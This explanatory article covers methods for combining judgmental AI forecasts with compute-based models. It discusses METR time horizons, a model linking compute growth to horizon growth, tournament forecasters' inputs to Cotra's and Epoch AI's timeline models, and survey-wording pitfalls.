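# Combining judgmental forecasts with quantitative models of AI progress

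## The two kinds of forecast and the places where they can be joined

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) come from human judgment and from quantitative models. Judgmental forecasts include surveys of researchers, debates among teams of practised forecasters, and probabilities that a crowd enters on a website. Quantitative models project the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms, then convert those projections into a date or a level of ability. The main reason to combine the two kinds of forecast is that they draw on partly different evidence and go wrong in different ways. Forecasters of energy demand, the economy and epidemics have long combined them. In AI the practice is young and mostly informal. A forecaster typically looks at a trend line, considers what could change the trend, and adjusts the projection.

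### Judgment and models

A judgmental forecast is a number or probability that a person or group reaches by weighing evidence in their heads. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a typical case. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI-testing organisation METR, forecast the length of software task that the best AI would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra suspected that recent progress was faster than the long-run trend, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of around 15 and 40. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, because a model released in February was already estimated at about 12 hours.

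A compute-based model projects AI ability from the growth of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Its basic quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform while training a system, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for both factors by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms five times as efficient as those of the reference date amounts to 5 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. These quantities grow so fast that modellers count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A fivefold gain is about 0.7 OOMs.

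Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a model of this type in 2023. For each future year, the model multiplies the money a developer might spend on one training run by the number of operations a dollar buys, then by algorithmic progress, to get effective compute. It compares the result with an estimate of the effective compute required for transformative AI, meaning AI with economic effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Because the growth rates and the requirement are uncertain, the model draws each at random from a range, projects effective compute year by year, and repeats the process to produce many simulated futures. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of simulated futures in which effective compute has passed the requirement by then. With the default settings, this probability was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050.

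Epoch AI warned readers not to treat these figures as its authors' all-things-considered views, which would also account for what the model leaves out. The model limits the share of world output that one training run may absorb, and spending grows more slowly as it nears that limit. It has no term for a law that caps training runs, a war that stops chip production, or a stock market crash that cuts off credit. Spending follows a smooth curve within each simulated future.

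People can weigh such things without an equation. A forecaster can read a bill before a legislature, judge its chances and adjust a number accordingly. But people are bad at working out the consequences of their assumptions. A quantity that doubles every 131 days grows about 330-fold in three years, and few people would arrive at that figure unaided. If seven things must all happen, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all seven is 48%, but people who judge the whole chain at once often put it well above that. They may also give inconsistent answers to two related questions. A model avoids this kind of inconsistency by construction, though it applies bad assumptions as consistently as good ones.

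The two kinds of forecast can overlap, because people making judgmental forecasts may draw on models. When Epoch AI reviewed ten published forecasts of transformative or general AI, it classed five as explicit models and five as judgments, but noted that the people in the second group may already have used models as inputs. Cotra's judgmental forecast plainly did. In the review, the weighted average of the models had a median arrival year of 2089, against 2045 for the judgments. That gap overstates the disagreement, because several of the five models used historical base rates and no compute trends, and because Epoch AI combined the two groups by different formulas. The best-known compute-based model in the set, an earlier one by Cotra that took its compute requirement from estimates about brains and evolution, had a median of 2052. The dates are now old, but part of any difference between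 models and experts may still come from which models someone chose and how they averaged them.

A further difference concerns what a forecast assumes. A conditional forecast states what happens if some event occurs or some assumption holds; an unconditional forecast covers all the possibilities together. Model results are nearly always conditional, since they hold only if the trends and equations do. Judgmental forecasts can be conditional too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" during 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. They attach the condition that there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. To remove a condition, a forecaster needs the probability that it holds and a second forecast for the case where it fails:

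$$P(A) = P(A \mid S)\,P(S) + P(A \mid \text{not } S)\,P(\text{not } S)$$

Suppose a slowdown has a 20% chance, and a milestone has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 25% chance with one. The unconditional forecast is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25% = 53%. If one person gave the 60% forecast and another gave the 53% forecast, they would seem to disagree even though they might hold the same views.

Comparing forecasts fairly requires a scoring rule. The most common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster who believes $p$ but reports $q$ expects a score of $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, which is smallest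 when $q = p$, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call rules with this property proper. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper but penalizes overconfidence more heavily. A forecaster who puts 99% on an event that fails to happen scores 4.6, and one who puts 100% on it scores infinity. A single result proves little under either rule, so evaluators average over many questions and also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Long-range AI forecasts are hard to score because few have come due, and many of those that have depend on the same underlying trend, so they provide few separate tests.

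### Time horizon

Effective compute describes the inputs to an AI system, but forecasters now rely heavily on time horizon to describe its performance. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs an AI on each task six times, then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve for the probability of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% probability of success. There is also an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

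A two-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The AI itself usually finishes much faster, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work and come mostly from software. One of the measure's main developers reports in a METR note that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight.

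The same note says readers should take the error bars seriously. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The growth rate is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the whole analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

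The doubling time depends on where the count starts. In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated it with a suite enlarged from 170 to 228 tasks:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

The middle figure is the most sensible choice for calculations because it reflects recent progress better than the long-run average does, while the 89-day figure covers a short period and was reported without an interval. Even the middle figure is uncertain, since the re-estimate, which also used new testing software and a slightly different set of models, shortened the post-2023 figure from 165 days to 131. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, and its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving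 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports both rapid improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it.

### A small model linking compute to time horizon

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) connect the two sides in a few lines of algebra, which they use to ask how long a slowdown in compute spending would delay long horizons. Here $Y$ is the 50% time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and $E$ is experimental compute, the operations researchers spend trying out ideas. The letter $g$ denotes a growth rate, so $g_Y$ is the yearly rate at which the logarithm of the horizon rises.

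The starting assumption is that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in horizon that comes from a 1% rise in effective compute. The paper's estimate is about 0.454, so ten times the effective compute multiplies the horizon by $10^{0.454}$, or about 2.8.

Next comes an account of where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

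$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda, \beta > 0$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate $g_A$ is proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. More experiments raise it. Past progress lowers it, because the easy ideas go first. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, these two forces must cancel, which requires $\beta g_A = \lambda g_E$, or

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

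The $A^{-\beta}$ term slows algorithmic progress when algorithms are ahead of this path and speeds it up when they are behind. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate, half of any gap closes within months, so the model uses the steady state throughout.

Suppose finally that developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Then $C$, $E$ and their total $K = C + E$ all grow at one rate, and substitution gives

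$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_K$$

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If both rates were constant, the multiplier in front of $g_K$ was too, so $F$ is a power law. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

For practical use the unknown constants drop out:

$$\text{future horizon growth} = \text{past horizon growth} \times \frac{\text{future compute growth}}{\text{past compute growth}}$$

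"Growth" here means growth of the logarithm, so halving a fourfold yearly increase gives a twofold one. Halving compute growth doubles the horizon's doubling time. If the horizon starts at 10 hours and doubles every 131 days, it reaches about 480 hours after two years with compute growth unchanged. With compute growth halved, the doubling time becomes 262 days and the horizon reaches only 69 hours. The horizon reaches a month of work (167 hours) after about a year and a half in the first case and nearly three years in the second.

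Much of this sensitivity comes from the link between compute and algorithms. The paper's appendix uses a value of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$. If algorithms kept improving at their old pace regardless of compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms and varied the compute, so $A$ stays fixed and the model predicts that the logarithm of horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope for both families. A single slope fitted to 30 data points, covering about four orders of magnitude of compute, had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean a perfect fit. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. One explanation is that Meta trained all sizes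 of Llama on the same amount of text, so the balance between model size and training data, which affects how much a given amount of compute achieves, varied across sizes. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949.

This is decent support for a power law, though it comes from only two families, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. A curve that bends downward fits slightly better still, and if the bend is real, steady compute growth will produce less and less horizon growth. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it doesn't test the equation for algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimated from their numbers that algorithmic progress is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

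Equal proportional increases in time horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth that the small model projects forward may have been easier to achieve because systems were crossing that flat stretch.

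The most contested assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits the search for better algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research, improve their successors, and so speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the model as valid only until such a process begins. Their appendix adds human researchers to the equation, with weights estimated for OpenAI and a staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because human staff grows slowly. If AI made the effective research workforce grow as fast as compute, halving compute growth would lower horizon growth by only about a third in the same equation with the same weights.

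In 2026, Lifland and colleagues relayed METR's estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now makes progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They also relayed METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour, with no sign yet of a compute shortage, rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. He says a bottleneck could still appear somewhat later, which he always thought more plausible. He also attributes some of the faster progress to easy gains, such as those from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

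Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the small model, whose proportionality is based on steady growth from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, horizon growth should not speed up without a matching speed-up in compute growth. The model is still useful for estimating the effect of a change in compute if nothing else changed, but forecasting 2027 or 2028 also requires information from outside the model.

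### Four places for judgment to enter

One question is whether the 10-hour horizon will pass a month of work within two years. The simplest place to use judgment is in the model's inputs. For example, past data cannot settle how fast compute will grow, but forecasters can supply a range, from which the model calculates a forecast. Epoch AI filled several gaps in its 2023 model by polling its own staff, for instance on how far the pace of progress in computer vision carries over to potentially transformative systems. According to the METR note, a single parameter with little data behind it can move the answer from 2028 to 2050 in the AI Futures Model, which projects when AI will automate coding.

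Forecasters can also assign probabilities to events that the equations omit. Suppose they see a 20% chance of a market crash that would halve compute growth from now on. The modeller runs the calculation with and without the crash and gets a horizon of about 480 hours without it (80% probability) and 69 hours with it (20%). It is better to report both results with their probabilities than the weighted average of almost 400 hours, which matches neither case.

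The third place to join the two kinds of forecast is the model's set of simulated futures. Suppose 60% of the runs pass the one-month mark in time, while a panel of forecasters puts the chance at 45%. Without changing the model's equations, the modeller can give less weight to the runs that pass and more to the others until the weighted share is 45%. This also shifts the model's forecasts of other quantities, so the modeller can see what the panel's lower estimate implies about, for example, spending on chips.

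Forecasters can also leave the model alone and apply judgment to its result. Averaging the 60% with the 45% by some formula is called pooling. A forecaster can instead start from 60%, consider what the model leaves out, and settle on a different figure, as Cotra did when she moved from just under 20 hours to 24. However, the same worry can affect the forecast at several of these places. Forecasters who fear a crash may already have lowered their estimate of compute growth before anyone asks them how likely a crash is.

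## Using forecasts as a model's inputs

A compute-based model needs estimates of future quantities, such as how fast the largest training budget will grow up to 2050. A modeller can extrapolate these from past data or get them by elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or ranges from people. In elicitation, forecasters answer questions about quantities that can later be measured. The modeller then converts their answers into parameters and runs the model to see what they imply for transformative AI (TAI). Energy modellers have long used experts' cost estimates as inputs in this way.

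Both published trials of the method in AI used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts on AI and other dangers to humanity. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasons. Rose Hadshar wrote up both trials with the institute.

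### From question to parameter

The XPT asked how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. A model needs a starting level and a growth rate. If the forecast is $x_1$ for year $t_1$ and $x_2$ for year $t_2$, steady growth between them has a doubling time of

$$D = \frac{(t_2 - t_1)\,\ln 2}{\ln (x_2/x_1)}$$

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run in 2024 was 35 million dollars. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* derives a doubling time of 8.4 years from their medians for 2024 and 2050. At that rate, the cost grows about 8.6% a year and reaches roughly 300 million dollars in 2050.

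The forecasters expected spending to double about every four years until 2030 and every 12 or 13 years after that, rather than grow at a steady rate. Their median for 2030 was 100 million dollars, according to a correction in the discussion under Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, while the steady curve reaches only 57 million by then. A model with two growth rates would have reflected the slowdown after 2030.

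Hardware price forecasts need more conversion. XPT forecasters predicted the lowest retail price of one GFLOPS, a speed of a billion operations per second, but the models need the total number of operations a dollar buys. That depends on how long a chip stays in service and how much of its top speed it achieves, both of which the modeller has to assume. One GFLOPS of capacity performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations in three years at a third of top speed, and 4.7 × 10¹⁶ at half.

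For algorithms, forecasters in the tournament predicted how much more efficiently developers would train a system to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, than they had trained the early system AlexNet. The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2030 imply that the compute required halves every 1.6 years, an efficiency gain of 0.19 OOMs a year.

### Cotra's biological anchors model

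Cotra's 2020 model starts with a probability distribution for the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Her reference points come from biology: the computation performed over all of evolution or one human lifetime, the speed of the brain, and the information in the genome. Like Epoch AI's model, it then projects algorithms, prices and spending. It outputs the probability that someone can afford the compute by a given year.

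Cotra's model estimates when the compute to train TAI becomes affordable, which may not be when TAI arrives. She expected the output to overstate the chance of TAI in the first few years, when data or safety testing might delay it, and to understate it late in the century, when developers might have found another way to build it. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) notes that Cotra was willing to use the output as a rough estimate of TAI's arrival for dates 10 to 50 years ahead.

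| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ (for 2024) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | 1 billion dollars | 35 million dollars (for 2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the compute required | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

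Hadshar put the superforecasters' median forecasts into the model and kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required. The chance that enough compute for transformative AI (TAI) exists by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the chance by 2100 fell from 78% to 60%. In 2020, Cotra's median date for TAI was 2050; the new inputs imply about 2090. Combining the superforecasters' cheapest hardware with their highest spending and fastest algorithms gave a 32% chance by 2050, and the opposite combination gave 7%. The experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most aggressive set gave 51%.

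Spending growth made the largest difference. In the 25 years after 2025, the cost of the largest run doubles ten times at Cotra's rate and three times at the superforecasters' rate, a gap of 2.1 OOMs by 2050. The true gap is somewhat smaller because growth in Cotra's model slows as spending approaches 1% of the largest economy's output. The slower fall in prices accounts for another 1.2 OOMs.

Cotra forecast spending by working backwards from what a company might pay for a transformative system, about 100 billion dollars for the final training run in 2040. Many XPT forecasters instead started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some of their teams argued that training costs had stayed near 10 million dollars for years, or that a shortage of text would keep models small.

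Hadshar's own best guesses, made after reading both sets of arguments, gave 53% by 2050. She leaned towards Cotra on hardware and spending, partly because events had already overtaken some of the XPT's near-term figures. The same model's answers thus differed by 33 percentage points between two defensible ways of choosing the inputs.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, gets its compute requirement from a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of training data. Epoch AI estimates how much training compute would make a language model's output indistinguishable from a human expert's over a text about as long as a scientific paper. It treats this estimate as a soft upper bound, since developers may find ways to automate the same work with less compute.

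Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, replaced three of the model's inputs and averaged five runs for each set:

| | Epoch AI default | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | | | |
| Algorithmic progress (OOMs a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run (millions of dollars) | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| Yearly growth of that cost | 34–91% | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% |
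| **Results** | | | |
| Median year for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth was again the largest driver, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The starting cost had little effect. The figures in the expert column come from 14 to 19 people, only five to seven of whom specialised in AI.

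Hadshar's post gives Epoch AI's default range for the rate of algorithmic progress as 0.21–0.65 in the summary but 0.35–0.75 in the main comparison. According to Epoch AI's log of updates, the default was 0.35–0.75, from a staff poll, until 31 July 2023, and then 0.21–0.65, from data on computer vision, until 20 October. The post is dated 20 August, so 0.21–0.65 is correct for that date. Parts of the analysis may be older, though. Hadshar writes that neither XPT range overlaps the default, which is true for 0.35–0.75, but the experts' range does overlap 0.21–0.65. It is unclear which default produced the median of 2036.

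In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for spending growth to 146–246% a year and slightly raised its range for algorithmic progress. These and some smaller revisions moved the default median to 2029. The 57% probability by 2030 quoted earlier comes from this later version.

### The gap between the forecasters' inputs and their beliefs

After the tournament, the institute asked participants about TAI, which it defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters' median probability of TAI by 2070 was 3.75%. Cotra's model gives about 35% when run on the superforecasters' inputs, and the Direct Approach gives 53%. The experts answered 16%, while the Direct Approach gives 65% with their inputs. More people answered the survey than the input questions, but restricting the inputs to people who also took the survey changed the results by at most one percentage point.

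| Superforecasters | by 2050 | by 2070 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model with their inputs | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Direct Approach with their inputs | 38% | 53% | 66% |
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (tournament) | 20.5% | – | 74.8% |
| AGI exists (survey) | – | 13% | – |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year (survey) | – | 3.75% | 3% |

One explanation is that the forecasters reject the models' structure. Both models treat TAI as achievable once effective compute passes the requirement, while a forecaster may expect missing ideas, regulation or slow adoption to delay it for decades longer. Judging from the tournament's commentary, Hadshar thinks participants would be unlikely to accept either model's assumptions. A forecaster can hold such a view consistently. For example, they might see a 35% chance of enough compute by 2070, a 37% chance of artificial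 general intelligence (AGI) by then if the compute exists, and a 29% chance that AGI, if it arrives, will have pushed growth above 15% by that date. Multiplying the first two figures gives the 13% for AGI, and multiplying all three gives 3.75%.

The forecasters may also believe that TAI needs far more compute than the modellers assumed. The XPT did not ask about this, which is a serious omission, so both trials kept the modellers' distributions. One commenter on Hadshar's post reported that replacing only Cotra's distribution with one he considered reasonable brought the median to around 2030. A distribution shifted toward higher compute requirements could push it past 2100. Hadshar replied that the XPT inputs still matter a good deal to anyone who shares Cotra's view of the compute requirement.

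Some of the beliefs were incoherent. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% was 3% by 2100 but 3.75% by 2070, although an event cannot be less likely by a later date. The experts' medians were 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070. The medians could be out of order only if some respondents' own answers were. Similarly, about 26% of superforecasters put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, while 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years.

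Differences in definition also matter. Cotra defines TAI as software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The survey counts only growth that has happened, so slow adoption could delay TAI under the survey's definition but not under hers. In the same survey, the superforecasters thought AGI more than three times as likely as 15% growth. When asked in the tournament whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, they gave an answer for 2050 that almost exactly matched Cotra's model with their inputs, so there is hardly a gap to explain on that question. The comparison is loose, though, because the wording, incentives and numbers of respondents differed.

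Incoherence and definitions certainly contribute, because the survey shows both directly. To measure how much the other two explanations add, researchers would have to ask the same people the whole chain of questions: how much compute TAI requires, how likely a developer is to have that much by 2070, how likely AGI is if one does, and how likely 15% growth is after AGI. Forecasters whose answers multiply to their direct forecast disagree with the model. The others could review the mismatch and decide which answer to change. Giving random halves of the group different definitions of TAI would separately measure the effect of wording.

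### Errors of translation

Even forecasters who accepted both models might not think the parameters reflect their views, and the ImageNet question is the clearest example. Cotra expected efficiency to improve faster on a narrow benchmark, which researchers can work on directly, than on the broad abilities that TAI needs, so she lengthened the halving times she found in past data. Hadshar did not adjust the XPT figure in her main analysis. As a check, she multiplied it by 1.7, giving a halving time of 2.7 years, and the results barely changed. The Direct Approach makes this adjustment with a separate parameter, which multiplies the computer-vision rate by a factor with a median of about two thirds.

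Both adjustments slow progress, but recent estimates for language models are faster than the ImageNet forecasts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or 0.45 to 0.6 OOMs a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that required compute falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost an OOM. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* arrives at 1.76 OOMs a year by tracking the least compute that any model has needed to match a given level of ability. A new elicitation would have to specify one of these measures, and the model would have to use the same one.

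The hardware mismatch is less harmful. Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half to a third of the going rate for compute, while the XPT asked for the retail price at a chip's release. This explains a two- to threefold difference in starting price. Together, the XPT medians for spending, prices and algorithms imply that effective compute grows by about 0.3 OOMs a year, so a 2.5-fold error in price (0.4 OOMs) shifts the date by less than a year and a half, whereas an error in a growth rate accumulates every year.

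Summarising a panel can also distort its views. For the Direct Approach, Hadshar took the median of the forecasters' 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th percentiles as the ends of a range. This preserves a typical forecaster's uncertainty but loses much of the disagreement between forecasters. If three forecasters expected spending to grow by 5–10%, 10–20% and 50–100% a year, the combined range would be 10–20%, the same as the middle forecaster's. Spending would grow about fourfold in ten years at the midpoint of that range, compared with about 270-fold at the midpoint of the third forecaster's.

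Fitting a curve to a forecast range can also move the centre of the forecast. Epoch AI's specification draws the rate of algorithmic progress from a symmetrical bell curve fitted to the range. For the superforecasters' range of 0.09–0.2, that curve is centred at 0.145, although their median forecasts imply 0.19. If the trial used this specification, its central rate of algorithmic progress was about a quarter lower than the median forecasts imply.

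A further problem is that the Direct Approach draws its inputs independently. In reality they are likely to move together. Profitable AI would attract both money and researchers, which makes spending and algorithms rise together. Better algorithms might also reduce the need for large budgets, as some XPT teams argued. Let $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviations of the OOMs that spending and algorithms add over some period, and $\rho$ the correlation between them. The variance of the total is

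$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_a^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_s\sigma_a$$

Suppose two inputs each add 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) on average over ten years with a standard deviation of 1, both follow normal distributions, and transformative AI requires a total of 8 OOMs. If the inputs are independent, the chance of reaching 8 is about 8%. It rises to 12% with a correlation of 0.5 and falls to 2% with a correlation of −0.5. The median total is 6 in every case, so a modeller who looks only at medians will miss the effect of correlation.

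Hadshar makes the opposite assumption in her extreme cases for Cotra's model. She sets hardware, spending and algorithms to their most favourable values at once, as if the three were perfectly correlated. If they were independent, the chance of all three being at or beyond their 95th percentiles would be one in 8,000. So it is hard to read the spread from 7% to 32% as a 90% interval, which is how she describes it.

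A better procedure is to run the model once with each forecaster's answers and average the resulting probabilities. This preserves outlying forecasts and any tendency for people who expect high spending to expect efficient algorithms too. It doesn't capture the links that a single forecaster sees between the inputs. Capturing those links requires asking the panel conditional questions, such as how efficient algorithms will be in 2030 if the largest training run costs more than 10 billion dollars.

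### A vote share reported as a probability

The wording of a forecasting question can cause errors even before the answers are converted into model inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, is a recurring survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In one early question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), initially reported this estimated share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

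Readers pointed out that a forecast of a vote share is not a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The difference matters to a modeller who wants to give rapid progress a weight. If $p$ is the probability of rapid progress, $h$ the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $f$ the share who would choose it anyway, the expected vote share is $s = ph + (1-p)f$, so

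$$p = \frac{s - f}{h - f}$$

With $s$ at 23%, $h$ at 80% and $f$ at 10%, the probability is 19%. With a more divided panel, where $h$ is 60% and $f$ is 20%, it is under 8%. The question did not ask for $h$ or $f$. At least one respondent said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability. If many did the same, no formula will recover the panel's view.

The institute chose this design so that it could score the forecasts by counting votes, since nobody will be able to measure "rapid progress" objectively in 2030. Asking for the probability and the vote share separately would give a model the probability it needs and still let the institute score the forecasts. In a later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* avoids the difficulty by reporting forecasts of physical quantities.

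### Current LEAP questions that could serve as inputs

The best candidate for an input in that wave is the forecast for hyperscale data centres, which have at least 100 megawatts of capacity. The median expert expected their worldwide capacity to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and the superforecasters expected 86. The experts' figure implies growth of 17% a year, or a doubling time of 4.4 years.

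To turn power into training compute, a modeller also needs the number of operations chips perform per watt, the share of capacity that serves AI, and the share that goes to the largest training run. If operations per watt rose by 40% a year, total compute would grow by about 64% a year. The shares could matter even more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, far faster than capacity is forecast to grow across the whole sector. Those figures are company totals and do not give the cost of a single run.

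The median expert in LEAP also expected private investment in AI to double from 130 billion dollars in 2024 to 260 billion in 2030. This forecast is a weaker input because some of the money pays for salaries or goes to companies that don't train models. Forecasts of benchmark scores do not correspond to any parameter in Cotra's model or the Direct Approach.

Two questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the panel's eighth wave in 2026, work better as checks on a model's results than as inputs. For AGI, the institute now asks for the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The answer is a probability, but it measures how likely the panelists are to agree that AGI exists, not how likely AGI is to exist.

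The other question asks about near-term progress in METR's time horizon. Suppose a panel expected horizons to grow threefold a year, compared with 6.9-fold a year since 2023. Under the small model in the previous section, which ties horizon growth to compute growth, compute would be growing at 57% of its past logarithmic rate. If the same panel's direct forecast of compute growth were very different, the modeller would know to ask whether its members reject the proportionality or had never compared their two answers.

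## Using forecasts of policy and investment events

Forecasters who give one growth rate for AI spending up to 2030 have to fold booms, crashes and new laws into a single number. An event tree keeps these possibilities apart. The modeller lists events that would change the model's inputs, such as a market crash, a legal cap on training runs or a blockade of Taiwan. Forecasters give a probability and a date for each, and the modeller runs the model once for every combination, or branch. If $b_i$ is a branch and $T$ is the time at which AI reaches some goal, the law of total probability gives

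$$P(T \le t) = \sum_i P(b_i)\,P(T \le t \mid b_i)$$

The branches must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1. Each probability must also account for the events before it. Suppose forecasters give a blockade a 10% chance and a crash 30%. A blockade would very probably set off a crash, so the chance of both may be nearer 8% than the 3% obtained by multiplying the two.

### From an event to a growth rate

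To turn a yes-or-no event into a change in compute growth, the modeller needs to know when the change starts, how large it is, how long it lasts and whether developers later make up for any lost growth. Most forecasting questions provide only the event's probability and date.

If a goal is six doublings of time horizon away and the doubling time is 7 months, the trend reaches the goal in 42 months. Suppose forecasters see a 30% chance of a slump that halves compute growth from month 12 onwards. Under the small model of Whitfill and colleagues, the slump also halves horizon growth, so the doubling time becomes 14 months. The horizon has doubled 1.7 times by month 12, and the remaining 4.3 doublings take 60 months, so AI reaches the goal in month 72 if the slump happens.

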